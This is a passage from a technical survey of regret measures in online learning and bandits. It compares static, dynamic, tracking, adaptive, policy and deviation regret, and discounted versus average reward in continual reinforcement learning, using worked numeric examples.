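The frozen learner has no static regret on the thousand-round stream, because its comparator, rule A, is wrong in the same 400 rounds. Other comparators give the frozen and tracking learners very different numbers:

| Comparator | Comparator's mistakes | Regret of the frozen learner | Regret of the tracking learner |
|---|---|---|---|
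| Best fixed rule over the whole stream (A) | 400 | 0 | −399 |
| Best rule in each round (A, then B) | 0 | 400 | 1 |
| Best fixed rule over rounds 601 to 1,000 only (B) | 0 | 400 | 1 |

The two learners' scores differ by 399 in every row, so the choice of comparator affects only whether the frozen learner's score looks perfect or like 400 avoidable mistakes.

Learners that do update can fail in the same way. Hedge, with A and B as its two experts and tuned for 1,000 rounds, makes about 10 mistakes in expectation while it settles on A. By round 600, B's total loss is 600 higher than A's, so Hedge keeps following A to the end and makes about 410 mistakes in all. Its static regret is about 10, well within the guaranteed limit of 18.6, even though it is wrong in about 41% of rounds.

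### Comparators that may change

Dynamic regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparator that may make a different choice in each round. If $u_t$ is the comparator's choice in round $t$, then

$$D_T(u_1, \dots, u_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u_t)$$

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity*, distinguish two forms of dynamic regret. Worst-case dynamic regret sets each $u_t$ to the choice with the lowest loss in that round, as in the second row of the table. A guarantee on universal dynamic regret has to hold for every possible sequence of $u_t$ at once. Static regret is the special case where every $u_t$ is the best fixed choice. In bandit problems with random rewards, researchers usually compare the learner with the arm that has the highest average reward in each round, as in pseudo-regret.

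Tracking regret allows the comparator at most $m$ changes. On the thousand-round stream, the frozen learner's tracking regret is 0 for $m = 0$ and 400 for $m = 1$. It stays at 400 for larger $m$ because one change is enough for a perfect score.

Adaptive regret keeps the comparator fixed but looks at every interval of the stream and reports the worst static regret on any of them. The original version puts no restriction on the interval's length. Orabona objects that in the worst case this number is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$, so a guarantee of that size has no content for short intervals. Over 10,000 rounds, a limit of 100 says nothing about an interval of 100 rounds, on which no learner can lose more than 100 anyway. The strongly adaptive version therefore gives a separate value for each interval length $\tau$:

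$$A_T(\tau) = \max_{s}\Big[\sum_{t=s}^{s+\tau-1}\ell_t(a_t) - \min_{a}\sum_{t=s}^{s+\tau-1}\ell_t(a)\Big]$$

Unlike dynamic regret, this score can rank two learners differently from their total losses, because the learners can have different worst intervals. Suppose one fixed rule is always right. Over 1,000 rounds, learner P errs in every tenth round, and learner Q errs only in 50 consecutive rounds. Q has the lower total loss, 50 against 100, but its regret on its worst 50-round interval is 50, while P's is 5. An operator who can tolerate scattered errors but not an outage would prefer P.

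*Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also uses interval dynamic regret, the worst dynamic regret over any interval. All of these measures assume that the losses would have been the same whatever the learner did. If the environment reacts to the learner, the comparator's actions would have led to different losses, and policy regret accounts for this.

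Papers often credit dynamic regret to Zinkevich (2003), but Orabona traces it to Herbster and Warmuth (2001).

### Why no learner can do well against every changing comparator

*A Closer Look at Temporal Variability in Dynamic Online Learning* (Campolongo and Orabona, 2021) gives a short proof that dynamic regret must sometimes grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In each round, a fair coin sets the target $\varepsilon_t$ to $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$. The learner guesses $x_t$ before seeing the target, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(x_t - \varepsilon_t)^2$. The guess cannot depend on the coin, so the expected loss is $\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[x_t^2] + \frac{1}{2}\sigma^2$, which is at least $\sigma^2/2$. The worst-case comparator matches the target in every round and has zero loss. The learner's expected dynamic regret over $T$ rounds is therefore at least $\sigma^2 T/2$.

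With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 10,000 rounds, the minimum is 1,250. A learner that always guesses 0 reaches it. The learner's expected static regret is only 0.125, since the best fixed guess in hindsight is the average of the targets, which is very close to 0.

The coin stream is stationary, so this regret measures luck rather than drift. For this reason, Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) argue in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* that the worst-case form is unsuitable for stationary problems. When the losses come from random samples, the best choice for one sample can be far from the best choice on average, and a learner that follows the best choice for each sample overfits.

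Any useful guarantee has to say how much change it allows. The literature uses three main measures of change.

- **Path length** is the total distance the comparator moves, $P = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert u_t - u_{t-1}\rVert$. It applies when choices are points in space, such as the weights of a linear model. A comparator that moves by 0.01 in each of 1,000 rounds has a path length of about 10.
- **Total variation** is the sum over rounds of the largest change in any choice's loss, $V = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\max_{a}|\ell_t(a) - \ell_{t-1}(a)|$. In bandit problems it usually refers to average losses or rewards, so that random noise does not count.
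- **The number of switches** counts how often the rewards change at all, $M$, or how often the best arm changes, $S$.

On the thousand-round stream, the total variation and both counts equal 1. So does the comparator's path length, if we describe its choice by the weight it puts on rule B, which moves once from 0 to 1. On other streams the measures can be far apart, as three bandits with two arms show:

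| Average rewards over 1,000 rounds | Changes in rewards ($M$) | Total variation ($V$) | Switches of the best arm ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms at 1 and 0 that swap values once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One arm at 0.5, the other alternating between 0 and 0.4 | 999 | 400 | 0 |
| One arm at 0.5, the other alternating between 0.499 and 0.501 | 999 | 2 | 999 |

The second bandit changes constantly, but the same arm is always best. In the third, the best arm changes every round, but a learner that ignores the changes loses only 0.001 in half the rounds.

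### Achievable regret when the learner sees every loss

If a learner knew when the best expert would switch, it could start a fresh copy of Hedge after each switch. If $S$ switches divide the $T$ rounds into $S+1$ equal stretches, the regret with $N$ experts is at most $\sqrt{T \ln N / (2(S+1))}$ on each stretch and $\sqrt{(S+1)\,T \ln N/2}$ in total. For 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and three switches, the total bound is about 215, twice the bound for no switches.

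A learner that does not know the switch times can get fairly close to one that does by keeping every expert's probability above a small minimum. Orabona describes a variant of Hedge, from Herbster and Warmuth, that does this. On the thousand-round stream with a minimum of 1%, rule B has a probability of 1% at round 601 and overtakes A about 62 rounds later. The expected number of mistakes falls from about 410 to about 80. The drawback is that the learner still follows the wrong rule 1% of the time between switches.

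Another method is to restart Hedge every $B$ rounds, which handles slow drift as well as sudden switches.

The first is Hedge's regret against the best fixed expert in each block, which is at most $\sqrt{B \ln N/2}$ per block, or $T\sqrt{\ln N/(2B)}$ over all $T/B$ blocks.

The second arises because the best fixed expert in a block may lose more than a comparator that changes within it. Let $V_b$ be the total variation within one block, and take the expert that is best in the block's first round. By any later round of the block, its loss has risen by at most $V_b$, and the loss of any other expert has fallen by at most $V_b$. It is therefore never more than $2V_b$ worse than the current best, which comes to at most $2BV_b$ over the block and $2BV$ over the stream. Hence

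$$\text{dynamic regret} \le T\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2B}} + 2BV$$

Short blocks make the first term large because each restart discards what the learner has learned, while long blocks make the second term large because the learner keeps using outdated data. The best block length is proportional to $(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives a bound that grows as $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$. For 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and a total variation of 1, the best length is 193 rounds and the bound is about 1,160.

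Besbes and co-authors proved a bound of this order for restarted gradient descent, which needs an upper limit on $V$ in advance to set the block length. They also proved that no learner can do better in general when its feedback is noisy. With exact feedback, a learner can do much better with a simpler strategy, playing whatever would have been best in the previous round. Campolongo and Orabona show that the dynamic regret of this strategy is at most about $V$. The tracking learner uses this strategy, and on the thousand-round stream the bound and its actual regret are both 1.

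The same strategy fails badly when changes are frequent. If A is right in odd rounds and B in even rounds, the tracking learner makes 999 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, while either fixed rule makes 500. Campolongo and Orabona combine the strategy with a more cautious learner, which keeps regret close to the better of the two guarantees.

### Running learners at several speeds

When choices are points in space, the standard method is online gradient descent. After each round, the learner moves its point by a step in the direction that reduces that round's loss fastest, and then returns to the nearest allowed point if the step took it outside the allowed region. Let $D$ be the region's diameter, $L$ the steepest slope of any loss, and $\eta$ the step size. For convex losses, Orabona shows that against any comparator with path length $P$,

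$$\text{dynamic regret} \le \frac{D^2 + 2DP}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta L^2 T}{2}$$

Small steps follow a moving target too slowly, which is the first term. Large steps overreact to each round, which is the second.

Zinkevich's step size, proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}(1+P)$, where $P$ is the comparator's path length. A step size tuned to $P$ gives $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$, which is five times smaller for $P = 24$. Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. But a universal guarantee has to cover comparators with every path length, so there is no single value of $P$ to tune to.

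Their solution, an algorithm named Ader, runs several copies of gradient descent at different speeds:

1. Choose step sizes that double each time, starting from the best one for a comparator that never moves and ending above the best one for a comparator that moves as far as possible in every round. For $D = L = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, ten sizes from 0.01 to 5.12 are enough.
2. In each round, collect one point from each copy and play their weighted average.
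3. Measure the slope of the loss at the point played, and send this slope to every copy. Each copy then takes a step of its own size.
4. Use the same slope to estimate how well each copy's point did, and update the copies' weights as Hedge would.

The regret has two parts. The first is the regret of the copy whose step size suits the comparator, and the doubling ensures that some copy's step size is within a factor of two of the best. The second is Hedge's regret against that copy, which is small because there are few copies. Since the losses are convex, the loss at the average point is at most the copies' average loss.

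With $D = L = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, Orabona's version of the analysis gives these limits on dynamic regret:

| Comparator's path length | Gradient descent, step 0.01 | Gradient descent, best step for this path length | Ader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 365 |
| 12 | 1,300 | 500 | 965 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,418 | 2,341 |

Ader's guarantee is weaker than that of well-tuned gradient descent in every row, but Ader can be run without knowing the path length. In the last row, the limit for the small step is uninformative because regret on this problem can never exceed 10,000.

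Running the copies takes computing time. Returning ten points to the allowed region in every round can be slow if the region has a complicated shape. Zhao, Xie and colleagues show how to return only one point per round with a guarantee of the same order.

A learner can achieve low adaptive regret by running copies that start at different times, instead of copies with different speeds. Orabona describes a scheme that divides the stream into intervals of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and runs a fresh copy on each. Only ten copies are running at round 1,000, and any interval of the stream can be split into pieces from this set. The regret over any interval of $\tau$ rounds then grows as $\sqrt{\tau}$, apart from logarithmic factors. He also proves that a bound on adaptive regret implies one on tracking regret, by adding up the regret over each stretch where the comparator stays fixed. According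 to Zhao, Xie and colleagues, the relationship between adaptive and dynamic regret is still unclear for convex losses in general.

### Bandits have to keep checking

A bandit learner gets no information about arms it does not pull, so it can miss a change. In *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments*, Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) proved that a learner that sees every arm's loss can keep its regret constant however long the stream is, as long as the amount of noise and the number of changes also stay constant. In the bandit setting, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable even with no noise and a single change.

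A small example shows where the $\sqrt{T}$ comes from. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. A learner that checks the second arm every $k$ rounds loses 0.5 on each check before the change, at most $0.5\,T/k$ in total. After the change, it may take up to $k$ rounds to notice, losing at most another $0.5k$. The total loss is smallest at $k = \sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, checking every 100 rounds keeps regret to at most 100.

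With noisy rewards and $M$ changes, Auer and co-authors' EXP3.S algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KMT}$ for $K$ arms, up to logarithmic factors, but it needs to know $M$. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, point out that $M$ can greatly exaggerate the difficulty, because many changes leave the same arm best. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KT(S+1)}$, also up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of times the best arm changes, and it doesn't need to know $S$.

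The algorithm keeps a set of arms that might still be the best and pulls them at random. When the rewards show that an arm is no longer the best, the algorithm moves it to a second set and pulls it only occasionally. Detecting an improvement of size $\varepsilon$ takes a number of pulls proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the algorithm runs long checks for small improvements rarely and short checks for large ones more often. Once the algorithm has ruled out every arm, the best arm must have changed, so the algorithm starts again.

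Neither the count of best-arm switches nor total variation is the better measure on every stream. For the second bandit in the table of measures, whose inferior arm keeps changing, $\sqrt{KT(S+1)}$ is about 45. Replacing $S$ with $M$ gives about 1,400, which is more than a learner could lose in 1,000 rounds. For the third bandit, whose changes are tiny, the count of best-arm switches is useless, but $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$, the order of the best guarantee in terms of total variation, is about 126.

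### Better bounds on easier streams

The rate $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$ is a worst-case limit, so later work has looked for guarantees that improve when a stream is easy. In a 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues replaced $T$ with the path length $P$ plus the smaller of the comparator's total loss and the gradient variation, which measures how much the slopes of the losses change from one round to the next. This sum is never of a larger order than $T$ and can be far smaller. If the path length is 24 and the smaller number is 100, the rate over 10,000 rounds falls from 500 to about 56, leaving out constants. The improvement requires smooth losses, whose slopes do not jump.

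These results assumed that the learner knows how large the region of allowed choices is. Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning*, removed that assumption. Their algorithm allows choices of any size and does not need to know how steep or how smooth the losses are. The main term of its dynamic regret is of order

$$\sqrt{(R^2 + RP)\,G}$$

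where $R$ is the size of the comparator's largest choice and $G$ is the gradient variation measured only at the points the comparator visits. Measuring it there matters because, over an unlimited region, the largest change in slope anywhere could easily be as large in every round as the worst case allows. The computing time per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds so far. On the hardest streams, $G$ is proportional to $T$ and the old rate returns.

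### The objection of Liu, Kuang and Van Roy

These bounds all use a changing comparator. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) argue in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* that this is often not a sensible standard, and they trace the problem to the usual definition of a non-stationary bandit as one whose reward distributions change over time.

Their main example has two arms. The first pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The second has a hidden average reward that starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability. Before each later round, nature redraws this average from the same distribution with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

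If $q = 1$, the second arm's average is redrawn as 0 or 1 in every round, so the bandit is non-stationary by the usual definition. But a learner that pulls this arm sees independent fair coin flips, exactly as it would if the arm's average were always 0.5, and the bandit is stationary when described that way.

The comparator in dynamic regret knows the hidden average. It earns 1 in the half of the rounds when the second arm is good and 0.8 in the other half, so its expected total is $0.9T$ for every value of $q$. No learner can come close to this total when $q$ is near 1, because the last outcome gives almost no information about the next. The best policy is then to pull the first arm every time, which earns $0.8T$. An optimal learner therefore has a dynamic regret of $0.1T$, which would normally indicate poor learning.

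Weak regret uses a weaker comparator, which always plays the single arm with the highest long-run average reward, given the initial reward distributions. For any $q$ above 0, the second arm's long-run average is 0.5, so this comparator plays the first arm and earns $0.8T$. When $q$ is near 0, the second arm's hidden average hardly ever changes. A learner can try that arm once, keep playing it if it gives a reward, and return to the first arm if it does not. This learner earns nearly $0.9T$ on average, so its weak regret is close to $-0.1T$. A mediocre learner could also have negative weak regret here and look excellent.

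Here are the values for 10,000 rounds. The middle row uses a simple strategy that stays with the second arm as long as it gives a reward and otherwise checks it every 40 rounds.

| Probability of a redraw, $q$ | Learner's average reward per round | Dynamic regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.90 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 200 | −800 |
| 0.4 or more | 0.80 | 1,000 | 0 |

The problem with dynamic regret also occurs when $q$ is well below 1. Right after the second arm has given a reward, the chance that it will give one again is $1 - q/2$. When $q$ is at least 0.4, this chance is at most 0.8, so no learner can gain anything from the second arm.

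Liu and colleagues prove that, in a class of bandits whose arms' averages are redrawn in this way, the gap between the benchmark and the right one is $T$ times the difference between the expected value of the highest average and the highest expected average. In the example, that difference is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. They find the same effect when the second arm's average drifts smoothly, with a gap of about $0.27T$.

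They also argue that the usual definition leads to worse algorithms. Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for each arm from the learner's current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Versions for non-stationary bandits form beliefs about the current hidden average. In the example, they pull the second arm with a probability of at least $q/2$ in every round. With $q$ near 1, that is about half the time, and each such pull earns 0.3 less on average than the first arm would, so the learner loses about 1,500 over 10,000 rounds. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which treats the second arm as a coin with a constant average of 0.5, would never pull it.

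Liu and colleagues' own definition uses only the rewards. A bandit is stationary if the joint distribution of the rewards from any sequence of actions is the same whichever distinct rounds the learner takes those actions in. Both extremes of the example are then stationary, because pulls of the second arm are independent coin flips in any rounds when $q = 1$ and all give the same result when $q = 0$. In between, the timing matters. If $q = 0.5$, two pulls in neighbouring rounds agree 75% of the time, while two pulls far apart agree about 50% of the time, so the bandit is non-stationary. Liu and colleagues prove that if two bandits look the same to every possible learner, the definition puts both in the same class. The thousand-round stream is also non-stationary by this definition, because a rule's reward depends on whether the learner uses it before or after round 601.

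### What dynamic regret is still good for

In the example, an optimal learner has a dynamic regret of 1,000, so the value alone does not show how well a learner performs. Dynamic regret still ranks learners by the reward they earn, because the benchmark of $0.9T$ is the same for all of them. With $q$ near 1, the Thompson sampler has a regret of about 2,500, against 1,000 for the learner that always pulls the first arm. Since the benchmark is fixed, a learner that minimised its expected dynamic regret would always pull the first arm. The excessive exploration comes from trying to imitate the comparator, which minimising dynamic regret does not require.

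The theory does not guarantee low dynamic regret on this bandit either. With $q$ near 1, the hidden best arm changes in about half the rounds, so the bound $\sqrt{KT(S+1)}$ is about 10,000 for 10,000 rounds, and any learner meets that bound.

Liu and colleagues object to a comparator that follows every change in the hidden average. Universal dynamic regret also covers comparators that change less, including one that always pulls the first arm, against which the optimal learner has a regret of 0. But it gives a different number for each comparator, so an evaluator still has to choose one. The ideal benchmark would be the reward of the best possible learner, but Liu and colleagues note that this complicates the analysis. An evaluator can calculate this reward in a simulation as small as theirs, and the table gives it for $q$ of 0.4 or more.

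On a real stream, an evaluator can instead compute tracking regret for several values of $m$ and see how fast it rises. The frozen learner's regret on the thousand-round stream jumps from 0 to 400 once the comparator is allowed one change, which is strong evidence of a change that a better learner could have followed. In the bandit with $q$ near 1, the learner that always pulls the first arm also has zero regret when the comparator can't change. Two changes let the comparator switch to the second arm for one run of rounds in which that arm happens to be better, then switch back. The longest such run in 10,000 rounds is about a dozen rounds, so at a gain of 0.2 per round it adds two or three units of regret. The comparator needs thousands of changes to reach its full advantage of 1,000, and an advantage that grows this slowly is mostly noise that no learner could have predicted.

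## How should a learner be scored when its actions affect what it sees?

A learner that reroutes traffic, sets prices or recommends songs changes the losses it will meet later. The comparators described so far don't account for this, because they are scored on the same sequence of loss functions as the learner, which the learner's own actions helped to shape.

### Ordinary regret and policy regret

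Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe a reactive environment by letting the loss in round $t$ depend on all the learner's actions so far, $f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$. If the learner plays $X_1, \dots, X_T$, its ordinary regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t)\Big] - \min_y \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}, y)\Big]$$

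The comparator plays $y$ in every round, but the environment reacts as if it had played the learner's actions. No real player could get this result. Policy regret instead charges the comparator with the losses that its own actions would have caused:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t)\Big] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y, \dots, y)$$

If the environment does not react, the two are equal.

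Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, give a game in which they differ. The reward in each round depends on the learner's previous two actions. If those two differ, every action pays 0. If they are the same, repeating the action pays 0.5 and switching pays 1. With two actions, A and B, and 1,000 rounds, three ways of playing score as follows, leaving out small effects in the first rounds:

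| Learner's actions | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, … | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B, … | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| A, A, B, B, … | 500 | −125 | 0 |

The learner that always plays A has a regret of 500 because the comparator plays B after two As in every round and earns 1 each time. Actually playing B throughout would earn 0.5 per round, the same as always playing A. The learner that alternates earns nothing, but its ordinary regret is 0 because no action pays anything after two different actions.

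Arora, Dinitz and colleagues conclude from this game that low regret of one kind always rules out low regret of the other. The third row is an exception, but the first two show how badly ordinary regret can rank learners. Policy regret ranks them by total reward, because its benchmark of 500 is the same for all of them.

An algorithm can even lower its ordinary regret by making the comparator do badly. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe one that finds an action after which every choice has the maximum loss of 1, and then repeats that action, which leaves it with almost no regret.

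The same problem occurs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect and defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player's reward per round is 0.2 if both defect and 0.6 if both cooperate. Over 1,000 rounds, two players who always defect earn 200 each and have no ordinary regret. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action, earn 600 each. But their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the comparator defects in every round and the opponent is assumed to keep cooperating.

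The 2026 paper also uses a stronger comparator. The 2012 version compares the learner with a single fixed action, while the 2026 paper allows comparator strategies that respond to the opponent and change over time. Low regret is then possible only if there are limits on how much the comparator changes and on the memory of both the comparator and the opponents.

Ordinary regret is less misleading when the opponent is pursuing its own interest. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that both players have low policy regret if each uses an algorithm that has low ordinary regret and whose choices barely change when a few of the opponent's recent moves change. Hedge and EXP3 are such algorithms.

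### What a learner can guarantee

No bandit algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this by choosing an action that the learner has a positive probability of playing first. Every loss in round 1 is 0. If the learner plays the chosen action first, every later loss is 1, and otherwise every later loss is 0. With two actions, a learner that picks its first action uniformly at random has an expected loss of about 500 over 1,000 rounds, while always playing the action that wasn't chosen gives a total loss of 0. The learner's ordinary regret is 0 because its current action never affects its current loss.

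The trap needs an environment that never forgets. Suppose instead that the loss depends only on the current action and the last $m$ before it. A cost for switching actions is a case with $m = 1$. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret can then achieve low policy regret through mini-batching:

1. Divide the stream into batches of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$.
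2. At the start of each batch, ask the algorithm for one action and play it in every round of the batch.
3. At the end, give the algorithm the average loss over the batch as if it were the loss of a single round.

After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the environment remembers only the current action, so the losses are the ones that a player of that action alone would face. If $R(J)$ is the algorithm's regret bound over $J$ rounds, then

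$$\text{policy regret} \le \tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

The first term grows with the batch length because longer batches give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. The second covers the $m$ rounds at the start of each batch that are still affected by earlier actions, and the third covers an incomplete batch at the end. For the EXP3 algorithm, $R(J)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{J}$, the best $\tau$ is proportional to $T^{1/3}$, and the bound grows as $T^{2/3}$.

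With two arms and $m = 1$, the best batch length for 10,000 rounds is 16 and the bound is about 1,890, compared with a bound of 311 on EXP3's ordinary regret. For a million rounds, the best batch length is 74 and the bound is about 40,400, or 4% of the rounds. Dekel and co-authors later proved that no bandit algorithm can improve on the rate $T^{2/3}$ in general, even if the only reaction is a penalty for switching arms.

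*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to Markov games, in which two players' actions determine both the rewards and the next state. The opponent chooses its strategy in each episode after seeing the learner's policy. Limiting the opponent's memory is no longer enough to keep regret low. A memoryless opponent that changes its responses arbitrarily over time can make the learner's regret grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Even an opponent that always responds to a given policy in the same way can force the learner to search through its own policies almost one by one, and there are $2^{100}$ of them with 2 actions, 10 states and 10 steps per episode.

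The hard cases rely on opponents that respond very differently to similar policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora achieve policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ when the opponent has limited memory, responds in a fixed way, and responds similarly to similar policies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this rate to games in which each player sees only part of the state, provided the observations are informative enough, and proves a lower bound of the same order. The algorithm keeps one policy for a stretch of episodes, much like mini-batching, and ends the stretch early if the data contradict its model. It also covers opponents whose memory fades gradually.

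These $\sqrt{T}$ results are better than $T^{2/3}$ because the opponent's way of responding never changes, so they do not apply to a stream that also drifts for other reasons.

### Judging a learner from where it is

Policy regret requires knowing what would have happened if the learner had acted differently from the start. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object that this is impossible to find out in a world without resets. They propose deviation regret, which measures how much more the learner would have earned over the next $H$ rounds by changing its policy in a fixed way, such as switching permanently to one action, averaged over all the situations it actually reached.

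In the game with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the learner that always plays A earns 5 in each window of 10 rounds. If it switched to B for good, it would earn 1, then 0, then 0.5 eight times, which is also 5, so its deviation regret is zero. The alternating learner earns 0 and would earn 4 or 4.5 by switching to A for good. Deviation regret corrects the ranking here because the window is long enough for the environment to react.

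In the trap, the learner's policy regret is about 500 but its deviation regret is almost zero, because nothing it does after the wrong first move can reduce its loss. That is fair to a learner that had no way of knowing about the trap, but deviation regret would be just as low after an irreversible mistake that a better learner would have avoided.

Bowling and Elelimy also concede that deviation regret does not rank learners, because different learners reach different situations. They suggest using it to test whether a learner is adapting well, and accept that benchmarks may still need expected reward.

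### Total, discounted and average reward

Expected reward can mean several things. Reinforcement learning distinguishes episodic tasks, such as a game of chess, from continuing tasks, which have no natural end. An episode has a finite total reward. In a continuing task, as *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) points out, the total has no limit, so it cannot be used to compare two learners that both run forever.

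A common solution is to discount later rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the score is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{k+1}$$

where $R_{k+1}$ is the reward in round $k+1$. If $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 rounds away counts for 37% of an immediate one. The alternative is the average reward per round over an unlimited run.

Suppose learner P earns 1 in every round, while learner Q earns nothing for 100 rounds and 2 in every round after that:

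| Score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward over 150 rounds | 150 | 100 |
| Total reward over 1,000 rounds | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Discounted reward, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 100 | 73 |
| Discounted reward, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 1,000 | 1,810 |
| Average reward per round | 1 | 2 |

Discounting favours P or Q depending on whether $\gamma$ is below or above about 0.993.

Discounting from the start of a stream also hides late changes. Suppose each correct answer on the thousand-round stream earns 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The tracking learner scores 99.99 and the frozen learner 99.76, even though the frozen learner is wrong in the last 400 rounds.

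Researchers often train with one score and evaluate with another. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* notes that most leading algorithms maximise discounted reward but that their developers judge them by total or average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) follows this practice and justifies it by a theorem that if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy for discounted reward is also best for average reward. However, according to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), raising the discount factor slows convergence and can make learning unstable.

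### Average reward under a computation limit

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, with Benjamin Van Roy among them, argue that average reward is the right objective for a learner that never stops learning. They define it for a policy $\pi$ as

$$\bar{r}_\pi = \liminf_{T\to\infty}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{t+1}\Big]$$

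The running average may keep rising and falling instead of settling, and the limit inferior is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning. They propose maximising the limit inferior subject to a cap on computation per round.

They give two main reasons for maximizing average reward under a limit on computation. First, earlier work measured separate abilities, such as remembering old tasks or learning new ones quickly, without saying how much each matters. Average reward counts an ability only as far as it helps the learner in the future. Second, the limit on computation makes continual learning a distinct problem, because a learner with unlimited computation and memory could retrain from scratch on its whole history after every item.

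A learner with limited capacity may need to keep learning even if the environment follows fixed rules. Kumar and colleagues give the example of electricity prices that follow one pattern in each of two seasons. A large neural network can learn both patterns and then stop learning, but a network too small to store both does better by relearning the current one each time the season changes.

Kumar and colleagues use a coin example to show when average reward penalizes slow learning. In each round, the learner tosses one of two coins and is rewarded for heads. Each coin's probability of heads is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the coins never change, any learner that eventually settles on the better coin has the highest possible average reward, however slowly it gets there. Kumar and colleagues then add a chance in every round that a new coin replaces an old one, so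 a slow learner keeps losing reward and its average falls.

Suppose two new coins replace the old ones every 1,000 rounds. The better of two such coins lands heads two-thirds of the time on average. A learner that tosses the coins equally often for 50 rounds after each replacement and then uses the better one gets heads in about 65.8% of rounds. One that tosses them equally often for 500 rounds before choosing gets heads in 58.3%. If the coins were never replaced, both learners would have a long-run average reward of two-thirds.

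### Regret that never vanishes

Kumar and colleagues use the same framework to explain why regret per round may never fall to zero. They measure regret against a policy that knows a particular fact about the environment, and they call this fact the learning target. When the coins do not change, the natural target is each coin's probability of heads. A learner that can store enough information gradually learns the target, and its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

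For prediction with logarithmic loss, the best possible learner's regret per round over $T$ rounds is at most the entropy of the target divided by $T$. If the target is one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, its entropy is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.0007 per round.

A memory limit can prevent this. In Kumar and colleagues' bit-flipping example, the learner predicts the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Each bit differs from the one before with a fixed but unknown probability $p$. A learner with enough memory can estimate $p$ and eventually predict as well as if it knew $p$.

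Kumar and colleagues find that a learner that can store only one bit does best by storing the latest observation and basing its prediction on the average value of $p$ under its prior. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 with probability 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.42, so the learner always predicts that the next bit will be the same as the last. It is right 90% of the time if $p = 0.1$ and 10% if $p = 0.9$, or 58% overall. A policy given $p$ is right 90% of the time in either case, so the learner's regret averages 0.32 per round, however long it runs.

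A learner with a second bit of memory does better. If it also remembers whether the last bit flipped, and predicts that the next bit will do the same, it is right 82% of the time for either value of $p$. Its regret is 0.08 per round, which also never shrinks.

A learner whose regret stays constant may be too small to do better, rather than badly designed. Kumar and colleagues add that continual learning often has no obvious target, and they share Liu, Kuang and Van Roy's doubts about dynamic regret.

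### Bad starts and finite horizons

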